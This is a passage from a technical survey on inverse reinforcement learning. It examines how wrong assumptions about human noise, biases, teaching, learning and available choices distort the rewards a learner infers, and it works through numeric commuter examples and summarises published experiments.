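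Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same paths. The 120 participants who had already seen the person choose the café on earlier trips gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Participants without that background more often wrote that the person had a false belief or liked one shop more, and the learner also rated these explanations above inconsistency. After seeing the three trips, 54% of 50 participants thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their learner, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The result still shows that people don't simply infer that someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

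These experiments test whether the learner reasons as human observers do. Human observers could be wrong about what someone wants, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

### Which preferences should count

Even a learner with complete information about the person at the gym would have to decide how to handle their conflicting preferences. Before buying the membership, the person wants to exercise, but afterwards they don't. Both preferences come from the same rewards and weights, so the conflict isn't an error in the inference.

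Researchers usually settle the question by choosing a standard. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as the person's preferences, so they take the donut eater to prefer the café. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022) describes an assistant that infers a person's hyperbolic discounting parameter, k, but pursues a goal discounted exponentially with a factor of 0.95. In simulations, the person's plan agreed with the assistant's when k was 0.5 or less, but when k was 2 or more, the person behaved inconsistently and their actions conflicted with the assistant's goal. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is about AI systems with a duty to act in someone's interest, suggests that an adviser may help people by correcting such inconsistencies.

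One reason to side with the earlier preference is that people planning ahead can compare effort and benefit when neither is immediate. Another is that some people deliberately bind themselves to it, as the sophisticated person does by taking the detour. But the detour is also a choice made at one particular moment, when the person prefers the café. And someone who arrives at the gym tired may know better than they did when planning how unpleasant the exercise will be.

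An adviser who replaces the person's weights with exponential ones still has to choose γ. The gym plan is worthwhile if −1 − 16γ + 30γ² is positive, which is true for γ above about 0.59. The person's own weights don't determine which γ to use, because they shrink by a factor of 0.5 over the first step and 0.67 over the second. The plan is worthwhile if γ is 0.67 but not if it is 0.5.

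## Wrong assumptions about how noisy the demonstrator is

In the two standard noisy models, a wrong value of β (or of 1/α in the maximum causal entropy model) only rescales the inferred reward, and Skalse and Abate proved that this error does not change how the reward ranks policies. Their result assumes that one β applies to all the behavior, that the learner can infer rewards of any size, and that it has access to the demonstrator's whole policy. Without these conditions, a wrong β can seriously distort the inferred reward.

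### Noise that varies between situations

Suppose the commuter chooses between two trains every evening and morning. In the evening, the better train is worth 1 more, and the commuter has time to think and chooses with β = 2. In the morning, the better train is worth 2 more, but the commuter is half asleep and chooses with β = 0.5. The commuter picks the better train with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value between the trains. This is 88% in the evening and 73% in the morning.

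A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers a gap of ln(0.88/0.12) = 2 for the evening and ln(0.73/0.27) = 1 for the morning. It infers the right preference at each time of day but is wrong about which choice matters more. Suppose an assistant has one voucher a day for the better train, and the commuter has to take the worse train on the other trip. The assistant will use the voucher in the evening and gain 1, when using it in the morning would gain 2. Assuming a different constant β would not help, because that would change both inferred gaps by the same factor. If the two choices alternate indefinitely, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0.32.

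One remedy is to let β depend on the state, as Lerner (2024) proposes in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*. But if β can take any value in each state, the learner can't tell a careful commuter with a small preference from a careless one with a large preference without an assumption that links the states. For example, suppose the better train saves 10 minutes in the evening and 20 in the morning, and a minute is worth the same at both times. The reward gap between the trains is then twice as large in the morning, and the learner can infer from the commuter's choices that β is four times higher in the evening.

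### Rewards of a fixed size and small amounts of data

A wrong β distorts the inferred reward, rather than just rescaling it, if the learner already knows part of the reward. Suppose the fast train is worth 2 more than the slow one but costs a supplement of 1.5, which the learner knows. The net gap is 0.5, so a commuter with β = 1 takes the fast train 62% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 2 infers a net gap of 0.25 and concludes that the fast train is worth only 1.75 more before the supplement. If the supplement rises to 1.9, this learner will choose the slow train for the commuter, although the fast one is still worth the money. A similar problem arises if the learner considers only rewards of a certain overall size, because it then has to explain an unexpected amount of noise by changing the proportions between rewards.

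When data are few, β also determines how much each observation changes the learner's estimate. Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to the fast train being better by 2 and worse by 2, and then observes the commuter take the slow train once. The odds that the slow train is better become e^(2β) to 1. For a very noisy commuter with β = 0.25, those odds are 1.6 to 1, but a learner that assumes β = 2 computes odds of 55 to 1 from a choice that may have been a mistake.

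Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. If a choice earns Δ less than the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most e^(−βΔ). The true reward can therefore look exponentially less plausible as the assumed β grows, so they recommend erring on the side of a low β.

Their argument that a low β is harmless is weaker. They state that if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. But their proof leaves out the sum in the softmax's denominator, and the claim is false when that sum is included. If the true gap is 1 and the learner assumes β = 1, the probability of choosing the fast train is 73% under the true reward, but 88% under a gap of 2. The learner will therefore favor exaggerated gaps. In their simulations,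 however, underestimating β did little harm to the learner's final policies.

### Fitting β for each kind of feedback

Some kinds of feedback are harder for people to give than others. Ghosal and colleagues studied demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and emergency stops, where a person halts a robot partway along its path. If someone's β is 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, a learner that assumes 1 for both gives the demonstrations ten times the weight it should and the comparisons a tenth.

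They proposed measuring β separately for each kind of feedback. The person first gets a known reward function to pursue, and the learner finds the β that best explains their feedback. They ran simulations on a 10 × 10 grid with tiles of four colors, where the unknown reward was one number per color. The learner considered 1,000 possible rewards, all of the same overall size. It calibrated β on five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then received five about the unknown reward. The score was normalized regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for acting at random.

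With simulated Boltzmann-rational people, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average, and the learner did about as well as one that knew the true value. When people were noisier than β = 1 implies, it did much better than a learner that assumed β = 1.

Fitting β also helped with some demonstrators that no value of β describes correctly. One simulated demonstrator cared too little about later rewards and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. The regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. Fitting did not help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For them, the best β varied more across reward functions, so a value from the calibration tasks was less useful elsewhere.

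The choice of β matters more when the learner decides which feedback to ask for. In one simulation, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. A learner that assumed 1 for everything underrated comparisons and asked for the wrong feedback, which caused much of the harm. In another, the learner assumed 10 when the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the larger problem was how it interpreted the answers. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations for very noisy people. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of many options that reveal little, and a well-chosen comparison excludes them.

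Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They made the demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps per second and having the player's marker keep sliding if the player did nothing. For each reward function, the learner fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved the results from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and from feedback that the learner chose itself (p = 0.0001), but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. These results are encouraging, but the 35 trials came from only seven people. The method also assumes that people are as noisy when they pursue an assigned goal as when they pursue their own, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that such calibration may be difficult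 in some settings.

### A loss that grows with the square of the error

A bound in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* seems to contradict the claim that rescaling is harmless. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with parameter β and the learner assumes β̂, the loss is at most

(β/β̂ − 1)² · C

where C measures how strongly the best policy responds to changes in the reward. More data can't remove this loss, because the learner converges on the rescaled reward.

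The paper's measure of loss resolves the contradiction. It counts reward plus the bonus for randomness, weighted as the learner assumes, and evaluates a policy that is as random as the learner's model prescribes. Suppose the fast train is worth 2 more than the slow one, the commuter's β is 0.8, and the learner assumes 1. The learner infers a gap of 1.6, and its policy takes the fast train 83% of the time. With the true gap, it would do so 88% of the time. The slightly more random policy has a loss of 0.010, within the bound of 0.017. If the commuter's β were 0.9, the loss would be 0.0023, about a quarter as much. A policy that ignores the bonus and maximizes the inferred reward takes the fast train every day and loses no reward.

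The bound also applies only to small errors in β. If the learner assumes a β of 2 when the true value is 1, the loss in this example is 0.065, while the formula gives 0.035. The permitted error shrinks roughly with the square of the task's length. For the 100-step tasks in the paper's experiments, the condition would allow a relative error in β of only about 0.0005% if the vector of reward parameters has length 1. The rescaled true reward must also stay within the range that the learner considers, so the bound doesn't cover cases where the reward's scale is fixed.

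### Options that resemble each other

The softmax can have the wrong form even when the amount of noise is right. Suppose the railway adds a second slow train one minute after the first. For a commuter with β = 1 and a gap of 2, the Boltzmann model predicts that the share of fast trains will fall from 88% to 79%, because there are now two slow trains to choose by mistake. A real commuter might treat the slow trains as one option and keep taking the fast train 88% of the time. If they took each slow train 6% of the time, a Boltzmann learner would infer a gap of ln(0.88/0.06) = 2.7 instead of 2.

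Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this effect in *LESS is More*. They showed people a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a path. With one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 people saw two more paths on the right, just as short as the first. The Boltzmann model predicts that the left path's share will fall to 23%, but 41% chose it. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would infer from this that the left path is worth 0.7 more than the average path on the right, although the first group slightly preferred the right.

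Their alternative model, LESS, divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options there are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

where ξ is a path and s(ξ, ξ′) is its similarity to another path ξ′, based on features such as distance from an obstacle. Three nearly identical paths then count as about one. LESS predicted 47.5% for the left path, which was too high but much closer than the Boltzmann prediction.

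The same distortion affects rewards that a robot infers from movements, because possible movements form a continuous range and some parts of it contain many more alternatives than others. A Boltzmann learner learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. When simulated people chose according to LESS, a LESS learner gave more probability to the true reward than a Boltzmann learner did, but the Boltzmann learner did better when they followed the Boltzmann model.

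Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm. Each learner compared a demonstration with a random sample of other possible movements, and the researchers measured how much its inferences varied between samples. With single demonstrations, LESS was generally more consistent, though in one of the three tasks the only significant difference was at the largest sample size. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann learner was more consistent. Nobody knew the true rewards, so these results don't show which learner was more accurate.

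### Mistakes that repeat

The standard models also treat each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose a commuter took the slow train on the first day and has stuck with it out of habit. After the first day, a learner with β = 1 and the two hypotheses from before has odds of 7.4 to 1 that the slow train is better. After ten days, the odds are about 485 million to 1, although the last nine days reflect only the habit.

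Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) address such repeated mistakes in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. Their model assumes that a person makes a noisy choice of a whole policy, with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

and then acts on it. Past actions now help to predict future ones. If someone takes the second-best route to work four days in a row, the model predicts that they will probably take it on the fifth day, even if it knows that they want the shortest route. The standard model goes on predicting the shortest one.

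The test data were recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup together. The standard noisy model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on a large set of recordings from the game, by adapting to each player within an episode of less than three minutes.

Laidlaw and Dragan used known rewards in these tests and left reward inference to future work. They argue that if a model can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behavior. This claim is too strong, because a learner with the wrong constant β also predicts actions badly, but it only rescales the reward and still gets the policy order right. Treating a habit as many independent choices, however, can make the learner almost certain of a preference that the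 person doesn't have.

### Demonstrators whose losses are bounded

A learner doesn't have to assume a particular form of noise if it is given a limit on how far the demonstrator's expected return falls below the optimum. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study this approach with one optimal demonstrator and several others. For each of the others, the learner is given a number ξ such that, from any state, that demonstrator's expected return is at most ξ below the optimal one. The learner then keeps every reward function under which the first demonstrator is optimal and the others stay within their limits.

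An optimal traveler who always takes the fast train reveals only that the fast train is at least as good as the slow one. If a second traveler always takes the slow train and loses at most 0.5, the gap in value between the trains is between 0 and 0.5. If the second traveler takes the slow train only 12% of the time, the same bound allows a gap of up to 0.5/0.12, or about 4.2. In general, the learner learns most from a demonstrator who behaves very differently from the optimal one but loses little. Poiani and colleagues proved that each extra demonstrator limits only how bad an action can be, and only for actions that this demonstrator takes and the optimal one doesn't.

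In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) proved that flawed demonstrators can be enough to infer the reward if the bounds on their losses are tight and every seriously wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator's loss above its bound. They also constructed cases in which their bound on the error is arbitrarily small, but maximum entropy IRL stays wrong by a constant amount, even with a separate β for each demonstrator.

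In one test, 20 portals offered shortcuts across a grid, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. Kim and colleagues used the inferred reward to measure how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the policy that maximized that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. The demonstrators missed portals out of ignorance, which a softmax describes badly. Maximum entropy IRL was also run with β = 1 for every demonstrator, so a better choice of β might have narrowed the difference.

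Both methods replace assumptions about noise with assumed bounds on losses, which someone has to supply. A bound that is too low can exclude the true reward, so Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the results. A bound of 0.5 also means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the reward, because dividing every reward by 100 divides every loss by 100. Neither bounds on losses nor the optimality model can rule out a reward that is the same for every action. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that satisfies the bounds and most favors the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

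## Systematic biases treated as random mistakes

A systematic bias pushes a person's choices in the same direction each time, whereas random mistakes vary in direction. The Boltzmann model treats all mistakes as random, so a learner that uses it infers that the action a demonstrator chooses most often is the one they value most. If a bias makes a worse action the most common one, the learner wrongly infers a preference for that action.

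Suppose the commuter at North station is an optimist. The express gives a reward of 2.5 when it is on time, which is 80% of days, so it is worth 2 on average, the same as the local. But the commuter believes it is on time on 98% of days and values it at 2.45. With β = 1, they take it 61% of the time. A learner that is given the true odds and assumes the commuter knows them infers that the express is worth 0.45 more than the local. To explain this, it may raise the reward for a punctual express from 2.5 to about 3.1. More data or a different positive β would not remove this false preference.

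### Simulating biased demonstrators

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measures the harm from such misreadings using simulated demonstrators. Experimenters can't choose a real person's biases and don't know the person's true reward function, so they couldn't check the inference against it. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of the standard equation for optimal values, such as the maximum over actions or the discount factor.

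| Bias | What the demonstrator does differently |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replaces the maximum with an average weighted toward better actions (β) |
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to the power n and rescales, so likely outcomes seem more certain when n is above 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales |
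| Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than proportionally, and gives losses c times the weight |
| Extremal bias | Cares about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Uses too low a γ |
| Short planning | Looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future little |

The optimistic commuter follows the third row with ω = 1, since 0.8 × exp(2.5) is 98% of the sum 0.8 × exp(2.5) + 0.2 × exp(0).

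Their measure was log loss, the average of −ln P(true reward | data). It is zero if the learner is certain of the truth and has no upper limit, so a learner that is confidently wrong has a higher loss than one that knows nothing. In their first test, the unknown reward consisted of three numbers, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidates. A learner that ignored the data would have a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.2. The demonstrators acted in 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and the learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps.

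Chan and colleagues first gave the learner the correct model of each bias. With 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the demonstrator revealed more about the reward than an optimal one did, although they had expected biased behavior to be less informative. Optimism was the most informative. The comparison favors the biases because it uses the best strength of each, and many other strengths made the inference worse.

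A bias can make behavior more informative about rewards. In a small grid with a hole and two rewards, an optimal walker goes around the hole to the larger reward whether the two are worth 4 and 1 or 4 and 0, so its path doesn't show which value the smaller reward has. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0.

The same thing happened in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge between two slower ones. The four candidate rewards differed only in the weight they gave to keeping up speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost exactly the ln 4 = 1.386 it would have with no data. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it swerved off the road to overtake if the reward gave speed enough weight. The log loss then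 fell to 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the true reward instead of 25%.

Chan and colleagues also tried an algorithm that returns a single estimate of the reward. With the seven-step driver, the estimated weights pointed in a very different direction from the true ones (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction), but a car that optimized them still achieved 86% of the possible improvement over driving straight ahead. The algorithm started its search from the true weights, so these results probably overstate how well it works.

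### Assuming Boltzmann rationality by default

Next, Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the demonstrator's actual bias. Inference became much worse, and the decline was far larger than the differences between correctly modeled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the data and keep its prior.

They illustrate the failure with another walker in the grid, who plans at most four steps ahead and heads for the reward at the bottom. The reward at the top is too far away to affect the plan. A learner that models this limit infers only that the bottom reward is worth having. A Boltzmann learner infers that the top reward can't be much larger, or the walker would have gone there. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 10, a step worth 1 less than the best step is about 22,000 times less likely, so even one such choice can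 nearly rule out the true reward.

The choice of β and the use of log loss both make the result look more severe. A learner with a lower β would have been less confident in its mistakes, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β greatly reduced the regret from one kind of biased demonstrator. But no positive β would make the Boltzmann learner interpret the walker's behavior correctly, because with any positive β, it treats heading for the bottom as evidence against a large reward at the top.

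A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than the Boltzmann learner. A learner that confused short planning with a low discount factor also did better. However, Chan and colleagues warn that a learner needs a precise model to benefit from the extra information in biased behavior.

### Varying the size of the bias

Hong and colleagues varied the error in the human model gradually to test whether a small error in the model produces only a small error in the inferred reward, as their upper bound predicts under its assumptions. Comparing only a right and a wrong model would not show this.

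Hong and colleagues ran their first tests on three 8 × 4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The learner knew everything except the value of the goal, and assumed that the demonstrator was noisily optimal. The experimenters started with a demonstrator who fitted this assumption, then gradually increased the bias. In one series, the demonstrators underestimated the chance of going astray, so they made for the goal even when the route was dangerous. In another, they used too low a discount factor and settled for the waypoint. The experimenters computed exactly how often each demonstrator would visit each state, so the learner's errors did not come from a shortage of data.

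Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, was a harder test with continuous states and actions. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed sideways and landed short of the pad. Others were beginners, which Hong and colleagues simulated by stopping a pilot's training early.

In both settings, the squared error in the reward rose with the divergence between the demonstrator and the model. Hong and colleagues describe the relation as sub-linear, meaning that the error grew less than proportionally. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the bias did. In one of the grids, for example, a given misjudgment of the odds caused an unusually large reward error, but it also changed the demonstrator's behavior unusually much.

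The sub-linear shape is less reassuring than it seems. The learner considered only goal values between 1 and 4, so with a true value of 3 the squared error could not exceed 4, and the curve had to flatten eventually. A sub-linear relation also means the reward error is largest relative to the divergence when the divergence is small.

For the test with real people, ten players flew a version of the lander with simpler controls. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a policy to imitate them, which served as the demonstrator. The learner's model acted like this imitation policy with probability α and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a large reward error. The result was similar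 when they kept the model optimal and made the demonstrator the mixture.

At α = 1, the model and the demonstrator are identical, so a small error is expected. The smooth fall in error as α approaches 1 is more informative, but it shows only one of many ways a model could approach the demonstrator. A researcher improving a model of people doesn't know the true model and may fix one error while introducing another. Pooling the players also removed the differences between them, which a model of any single person would have to get right.

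### Demonstrators who are teaching

People may also depart from the usual model on purpose. Someone who knows a robot is watching may choose actions that make their goal obvious over others that would serve it equally well. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) asks whether it is safer to assume that people are teaching or that they are simply pursuing their goal (acting "literally").

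In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and wants to find out whether walking on the grass is too. If it is, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. If the robot assumes the person is literal, it lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, but if it assumes the person is teaching, it lowers that probability to zero, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed.

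If a literal person is happy to walk on grass, then half the time the robot that assumes teaching will become certain of something false. The opposite mismatch is milder. When a teacher avoids the grass, the robot that assumes literal behavior is too cautious, but it still gives the right answer a probability of 2/3.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any task where person and robot share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the inference. Let H₀ be the literal person and H₁ the teacher. Let R₀ be the robot that responds best to H₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. Then the payoffs satisfy

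U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because teaching is defined as behavior that helps a robot that takes actions literally at least as much as literal behavior would. So misreading a teacher as literal is never worse than misreading a literal person as a teacher. The proof holds even if people teach suboptimally, as long as their teaching is no worse for that robot than literal behavior.

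To test this, they reused data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), which had found that standard IRL algorithms learn more from people who are showing a task than from people who are just doing it. Sixty participants moved through grids with a goal and three colors of tile. Each color was either safe or costly, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and also earned the points that person earned. These teachers tended to visit several safe colors and even walked in loops over safe tiles.

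As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with teachers, though not significantly. Part of the reason may be that some participants in the teaching group didn't teach, since the literal model described 30% of that group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the result, so real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways.

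Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted the teachers' actions much better did not improve its inferences. Steinhardt and Evans had warned that better prediction need not mean better inference, and Milli and Dragan proved it with a small example, which we adapt here to the commuter. On three mornings when the commuter was in a hurry, they took the fast train twice and the bus once. On six mornings when they weren't, they took the bus twice and the slow train four times. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 wrongly predicts that an unhurried commuter takes the bus on two mornings in three, so it gives the observed choices a quarter of the probability that Model 1 does.

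Suppose a learner has to infer from each choice whether the commuter was in a hurry, and considers the two possibilities equally likely beforehand. Only the bus is ambiguous. On the three bus mornings, model 1 gives each possibility 1/2, so the probability of three correct answers is 1/8. Model 2 gives 2/3 to "not in a hurry", which is true on two of the three mornings, so the probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.15. Model 2 predicts choices less well but gives better inferences here because its error happens to offset the error in the prior. The commuter was unhurried twice as often as hurried, and with a prior that reflected this, model 1 would do just as well. Improving one part of a learner's assumptions can therefore make its inferences worse while another part is still wrong.

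### Demonstrators who are still learning

A beginner's choices depend on what they have learned so far as well as what they want. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) show that this can help an IRL algorithm that accounts for it. Suppose two buttons each dispense an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the choice of button doesn't matter, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who presses one button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they prefer apples and switch if they prefer bananas.

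In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, one algorithm modeled a beginner as a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator, ignoring that the beginner was still learning. Even after 181 demonstrations, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above the initial 4%. The earliest demonstrations caused the most error, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. Assuming the wrong kind of learning process usually did much less harm than assuming none.

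*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives more theoretical support for ignoring the early mistakes, if the demonstrator's estimates converge to the true values and the observer knows β. The observer can then count how often the demonstrator takes each action and invert the softmax. Suppose a new commuter chooses between the fast and slow trains at random for 20 mornings, then chooses Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1 and a gap of 2 between the trains' values. After 200 mornings in total, the observer infers a gap of 1.68, and after 1,000 mornings a gap of 1.93. However, the error bound is weak if the demonstrator rarely takes some of the actions, and the convergence assumption excludes people who settle on a habit before trying the alternatives.

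The paper also considers the case where the observer knows only that the demonstrator's average loss per step approaches zero over time. Guessing that the demonstrator's latest choice is best then works nearly as well as the demonstrator's own behavior. But, as with an optimal demonstrator, the observer can't learn how good the other options are.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the demonstrator currently believes about the rewards, which may differ from the truth. They study bandit problems, where someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Their demonstrators choose each option roughly as often as they think it likely to be the best. The probability of choosing option a is

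q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a))

where μ(a) is the believed average reward, σ(a) is the demonstrator's uncertainty about it, v is an increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who knows v and can work out the uncertainty from the number of past tries can invert this formula to find the differences in μ.

A Boltzmann learner would misinterpret such a person's choices. Suppose v is the cumulative normal distribution and the commuter always believes the fast train is better by 0.5. If their uncertainty about each train is 0.5, they take the fast one 69% of the time. Once experience has halved that uncertainty, they take it 84% of the time. With β = 1, a Boltzmann learner would infer that the gap had grown from 0.8 to 1.7, although the commuter still believes it is 0.5 and has only become more certain.

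The inversion works only while the demonstrator is still exploring, because near-certain choices again reveal too little about the size of a gap. Petriconi and colleagues proved a bound on the error for demonstrators who differ slightly from the assumed formula, and the error stayed moderate in simulations with the wrong v. But in their test with estimated probabilities, the simulated demonstrator made at least 500 choices between belief updates, and people seldom make the same choice that often without learning from it.

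### Experiments and worst-case theorems

Results like these can't refute the worst-case theorems, which state that some demonstrator close to the model leads to a badly wrong reward. Experiments can only suggest how common such demonstrators are. Hong and colleagues' evidence is reassuring about demonstrators whose behavior has sharp spikes at exactly the observed actions. Their Lunar Lander tests had continuous actions, as the theorem about that case requires, and none of the biases they tried caused a comparable failure.

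The experiments provide much less evidence about Skalse and Abate's theorems. Potential shaping and canceling terms can't arise when the only unknown is the value of a goal or the position of a pad. The experiments also didn't test near-indifference. In the grids, the goal's true value was three times the waypoint's, and the learner considered only goal values at least as high as the waypoint's, so it could not have inferred the opposite preference.

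Chan and colleagues allowed only two or three unknown numbers in their random problems and small grid, and still found errors worse than those from learning nothing. This is consistent with the smooth curves from Hong and colleagues, because Chan and colleagues' demonstrators could be far from the Boltzmann model, and a bound proportional to the divergence permits large errors when the divergence is large. The ten lander players show that real people can be far enough from the model to matter even in a simple game.

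A more demanding experiment would let the learner assign a separate reward to every state and action, and score the inferred reward by the regret it causes after the environment changes. The experimenters would also search among plausible biases for the most harmful one, instead of strengthening a few biases chosen in advance. Small errors in such a test would be much better evidence that the worst cases are rare in practice.

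## Wrong assumptions about which options were available

What a choice reveals about someone's preferences depends on the alternatives. A commuter who takes the slow train while the fast one is running probably has a reason to prefer it, but the same choice is little evidence of such a preference if a strike has stopped the fast train. The data usually record what the person chose but not the other options, so the learner has to assume what the alternatives were.

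### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, the choice set C. The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

with the sum running over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates each option into robot behavior that the reward function can score.

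| Feedback | Options in the choice set | Behavior that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | That trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot or carrying on |

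When a person compares two trajectories, the learner knows the choice set, because the person sees only those two. The learner has to assume what the options were for a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that "we may get it wrong". They also suggest learning from the type of feedback a person gives, since someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it. The learner then also has to assume which types of feedback the person knew about, and the person may not have known that they could correct the robot.

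The choice set enters the formula through the sum in the denominator. Suppose β = 1 and a person picks option A, worth 1, over option B, worth 0. There is also an option C, worth 3 under hypothesis 1 and −1 under hypothesis 2, and the learner considers the two hypotheses equally likely. If C was unavailable, the probability of picking A is e/(e + 1), or 73%, under both hypotheses, so the choice says nothing about which is right. A learner that thinks C was available calculates

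P(A | hypothesis 1) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e³) = 0.114

P(A | hypothesis 2) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.665

and raises the probability of hypothesis 2 from 50% to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.114), or about 85%. It has interpreted the absence of C from the data as a rejection of C. Every further choice, whether of A or of B, multiplies the odds by the same factor of 5.8, so after ten choices they are about 45 million to 1.

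The reverse error is milder here. If C was available and the person picked A anyway, a learner that leaves C out stays at 50% when it should have moved to 85%. It misses some information but isn't misled, because under the softmax the odds of A against B don't depend on the other options. (Real choices can break this rule, as with the near-duplicate trains and paths discussed earlier.)

### How much harm each kind of mismatch does

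*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. They never considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. Unlike the demonstrators who were wrong about the dynamics, the shopper has no false beliefs about what choosing either packet would lead to. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

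Freedman and colleagues classified these errors by how the set of options the learner assumes differs from the true set, and by whether the best option across both sets was available to the person. They left out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set, because the learner can then detect that its assumption is wrong.

The experiments tested each class in four 20 × 20 grids with lava and a goal. The learner had to infer the rewards for touching lava and for each step. Each combination of class and grid had six random pairs of choice sets, one true and one assumed, drawn from the paths that are optimal under at least one candidate reward. A simulated person demonstrated the best path in the true set, and the learner interpreted it using the assumed set. Regret was the true reward lost compared with a learner that knew the true set, so it could be negative if the error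 helped.

| Did the person have the best option? | Assumed choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Yes | Omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
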